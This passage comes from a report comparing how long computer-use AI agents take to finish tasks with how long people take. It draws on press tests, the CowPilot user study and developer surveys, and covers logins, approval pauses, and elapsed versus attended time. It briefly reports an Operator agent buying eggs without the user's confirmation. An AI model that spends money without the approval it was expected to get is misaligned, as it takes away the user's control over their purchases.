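The half hour also depended on an existing list. Collecting the screenshots and links took less than five minutes, but the journalist estimated that writing out brands and quantities from scratch would have taken at least 15 minutes. The agent's first pass left out several products, and the journalist had to switch to another branch and tell the agent which branch to use.

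Several people who use current agents describe the agents' speed without timing it. In *AI #151* (January 2026), thezvi judged Anthropic's Claude for Chrome good but slow. Furze (2026), who regularly uses the same extension, wrote in *Computer Using AI is Solved* in September that newer models had mostly solved computer use. Reece (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra could crop complicated shapes in an image editor "very quickly". These impressions fit the faster benchmark times of 2026, but they can't show how much time a user saves.

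### Delays on live websites

A slow page on a live website delays both agents and people, so it lengthens the agent's task time but lowers the ratio of the agent's time to the person's. If an agent takes 120 seconds and a person takes 30, the agent takes four times as long. If slow pages add 60 seconds to both times, they become 180 and 90 seconds, and the agent takes only twice as long.

Logins affect agents more than people because a person's browser is often already signed in, while an agent running on a separate cloud computer may have to sign in to each site first. In *ChatGPT Agent*, Lee (2025) repeated the grocery test in July 2025, and the agent stopped after six minutes because OpenAI's security filter had blocked the shop's login page. Lee fixed this by asking to log in and entering a password, which probably took well under a minute, but if Lee had been away for an hour, the basket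 would have been filled an hour later.

Newer products reduce the number of these stops. Muse can store a password and reuse it without showing it to the main agent. ChatGPT Work can also use sites that require a login without revealing the password to the model, according to *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* (Voorhees, 2026). Browser agents still return control to the user when they meet two-factor authentication or a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated visitors, according to Exame's *Navegadores com IA* (2026).

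Some sites block agents. The advertising agency Dentsu gave Muse and Dot, OpenAI's personal agent, a credit card and a set of purchases to make around Black Friday 2026. One retailer blocked all 158 of their requests, and another let through only three of nearly 150, according to Marketing Brew's *What happened when an agency gave AI agents access*. A person shopping at the same stores would rarely be blocked. The bank flagged four payments as possible fraud, and Dentsu had to clear them by hand before the test could continue.

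Usage limits can add a much longer wait. The French grocery order used nearly half of what the journalist's ChatGPT plan allowed in five hours, so a second order of that size would have left little until the allowance renewed. Atlas's session limit ended the contacts task after 12 rows. At 35 seconds per row, 100 contacts would have taken nearly an hour even without the limit.

### Pauses for approval and takeover

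An agent that can spend money or send messages usually has to stop and ask the user before doing so. Futurism quotes OpenAI's rule that Operator should ask before any significant action, such as submitting an order. The rule guards against what happened in early 2025, when a journalist writing in the NZ Herald asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery and walked away from the computer. A few minutes later, a phone alert showed that the agent had made a purchase.

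Google's Auto Browse asks the user to confirm sensitive steps. The user can also take over a task and hand it back, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. In the February test, the agent found discounted PlayStation Store games and added them to a wish list, but it kept asking for confirmation and stopped before finishing the task.

Users can sometimes choose how often an agent pauses for approval. Muse asks about some actions by default, and Engadget's *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse* suggests that cautious users switch it to "always ask". That setting reduces the risk of an unwanted action but adds pauses. According to Financial Express' *What is ChatGPT Wallet*, users currently approve a Dot's purchases with their face or fingerprint, but OpenAI plans to let them approve some in advance by setting spending limits.

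Requests can add up even when each is quick to answer. In Dentsu's test, Dot had 12 purchases to make and sent the person running it more than 100 messages in a week, or more than eight per purchase. If each took 30 seconds to read and answer, the messages alone would have taken more than 50 minutes.

### Elapsed time and attended time

These pauses make it necessary to separate two times. Elapsed time is how long the user waits for a usable result. Attended time is how much of that period the user has to spend on the task. If the agent works for a time *W* and pauses *K* times, then

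$$T_{\text{elapsed}} = P + W + \sum_{j=1}^{K}(r_j + h_j) + C$$

$$T_{\text{attended}} = P + \sum_{j=1}^{K}h_j + C$$

Here *P* is the time to prepare the request, *r* is the time the user takes to notice a pause, *h* is the time to deal with the pause, and *C* is the time to check the result. The second formula applies only if the user does something else while the agent works. If the user watches the whole time, attended time equals elapsed time.

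In this invented example, a job would take a person 10 minutes by hand. An agent works on it for 20 minutes and pauses four times, each time needing 15 seconds of the person's attention. The person also spends two minutes preparing the job and two minutes checking the result.

| | Time to notice each pause | Elapsed time | Attended time |
|---|---|---|---|
| User watches throughout | None | 25 min | 25 min |
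| User looks in occasionally | 5 min | 45 min | 5 min |
| User does the job by hand | No pauses | 10 min | 10 min |

Checking on the agent occasionally makes the job take four and a half times as long as doing it by hand but halves the time the user spends on it. But if each pause took a minute and a half of the user's time, because the user also had to get back into other work, the user would spend 10 minutes on the job and save no time.

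The French grocery order took half an hour, but it needed the journalist's attention for only part of that time, because the journalist worked while the agent filled the basket. The journalist still could not forget about the order completely because of the permission requests, which the journalist called too many to count. The journalist would use the agent again for a small basket with a ready-made list, but would do a large order by hand.

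Some software requires the user to stay on the agent's tab while it works. When Atlas opened the Ars Technica tester's work inbox, it displayed a warning that it would work only "while you view the tab". The tester could look at another device but couldn't use other tabs during the seven minutes the agent spent on the emails.

A Dot keeps working when the user's devices are off. Xataka's *Pedir las cosas antes de dormir y encontrarlas hechas al despertar* describes giving it jobs at bedtime and finding them done in the morning. In The Indian Express' *Put your AI agents to work with these 5 killer tasks*, a columnist asked both Dot and Muse to book a table at a 12-seat restaurant where other people always took the free slots first. Both failed repeatedly before Dot succeeded. The elapsed time hardly mattered because the columnist had never been able to book a table by hand.

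To work in the background, an agent must be able to wait, and some cannot. When the tester asked Auto Browse to listen to an online radio station for an hour and make a playlist, it acted as though time had passed and then stopped.

### How users and an agent divided the time

The most systematic figures come from *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026), a study of people using CowPilot. CowPilot is a browser extension in which an agent proposes each action and the user can let it proceed, pause it or take over. Twenty people each used it on live websites to complete 10 set tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for under $2,000, and 10 tasks of their own choice. The agent used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

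| Average per task | Set tasks | Own tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's time | 93.1 s | 71.7 s |
| Person's time | 23.9 s | 13.8 s |
| Total | 117.0 s | 85.5 s |
| Agent's steps | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| Person's steps | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Agent's time per step | 13.1 s | 11.8 s |
| Person's time per step | 14.9 s | 15.3 s |

The agent accounted for 80% of the time on the set tasks and 84% on the others. The 23.9 seconds covers only the steps people took themselves, and nobody timed the participants working alone, so the figure doesn't show that a person could do the whole task four times as fast.

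People took about 15 seconds per step, slightly longer than the agent and around five times the human average in *OS-Omni*. They probably needed time to work out what the agent had done before continuing. They also tended to step in at difficult points, such as CAPTCHAs, awkward menus and places where the agent was repeating actions without making progress.

The time users spent attending to the agent was probably much closer to the total than to the person's share. Guo and colleagues write that users had to monitor the agent continuously and that inspecting each step slowed the process further.

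Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether they had finished faster than they would have without the agent. The average was 4.05, almost exactly the midpoint of 4. These ratings are impressions, not measured times, and they come from a small group aged 20 to 30, most of whom used AI several times a day. People with less experience might have found the agent harder to supervise.

The recorded times also leave out some of the time participants spent. They could try a task up to three times but submitted only one attempt. Their 20 submitted tasks would add up to about 34 minutes on average, but a session took 60 to 90 minutes. Failed attempts, choosing tasks and saving the records would all have contributed to the difference.

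Guo and colleagues then changed when the agent stopped to check with the user. A second model predicted when the person was likely to want to step in, and the agent asked only at those moments. The part that carried out the task stayed the same. The rating for speed rose to 5.25 among 16 people, only four of whom had been in the first group. (The paper's appendix describes this as an increase in the time required, but participants were rating whether they finished faster, so a higher score is better.)

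In an earlier test, the general version of this kind of model caught only 22% of the moments when people had stepped in, and only about half of its alerts were correct. The better rating may therefore come more from fewer interruptions than from better-timed ones. Without new timings, it is unclear whether people finished sooner or just minded the wait less.

### When slowness matters

Abhyankar and colleagues argue that delays of many minutes make agents impractical for interactive work, but developers who have put agents into use often see no problem with slow responses. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), first released in December 2025, draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of other developers. Of the 53 who answered a question about response time for a system in use or on trial, 66% said the system was allowed to take minutes or longer to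 respond.

In 15 of the 20 cases covered by interviews, the agent could work without anyone waiting for it, and some teams ran requests in hourly or overnight batches. One agent prepared insurance approval requests for clinicians, and another helped engineers sort through software incidents. The other five needed an immediate response. They included voice agents, for which delay was the main obstacle to use.

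Developers told Pan and colleagues that agents taking minutes were still ten times faster than the human alternative. They said this mattered most where staff were short and the work was secondary to people's main jobs. The human time in this comparison may therefore include the wait for someone to become free. An agent that takes 20 minutes to fill in a form that takes a clerk 10 will still finish much sooner if the clerk can't start until tomorrow.

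This evidence applies only partly to computer-use agents, because the study covers agents of all kinds. It also includes only systems that organisations had decided to use or try, so systems that were too slow for their users had probably been dropped before the survey. The answers come from developers, who may be more patient than the people waiting for the results.

Pan and colleagues found that 68% of these agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. At the 6 to 15 seconds per step of the fastest computer-use agents, ten steps would take 1 to 2.5 minutes, which is too short for the user to do much else.

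In Exame's *Uma semana com os dots* (2026), a journalist who used a Dot for a week didn't mind waiting when the job could run in the background, but found the wait irritating when they needed the answer at once. One job, a calendar of economic events, went through many rounds of changes. Ten changes at three minutes each would mean half an hour of waiting.

A slow agent is therefore easiest to justify when the user can describe the whole job in advance, doesn't need the result soon and can check it quickly. Abhyankar and colleagues' objection applies most when the user has a document open and can't continue until the agent finishes.

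For very short tasks, even a fast agent may save no time. Typing "Double-space the first two paragraphs" takes about 7 seconds at the speed Burns and colleagues measured, and deciding what to ask for takes at least another second. A practised user could make the change by hand in about 15 seconds. To save time, the agent would have to finish in less than 7 seconds, which is roughly one step for Claude Opus 5 at low effort.
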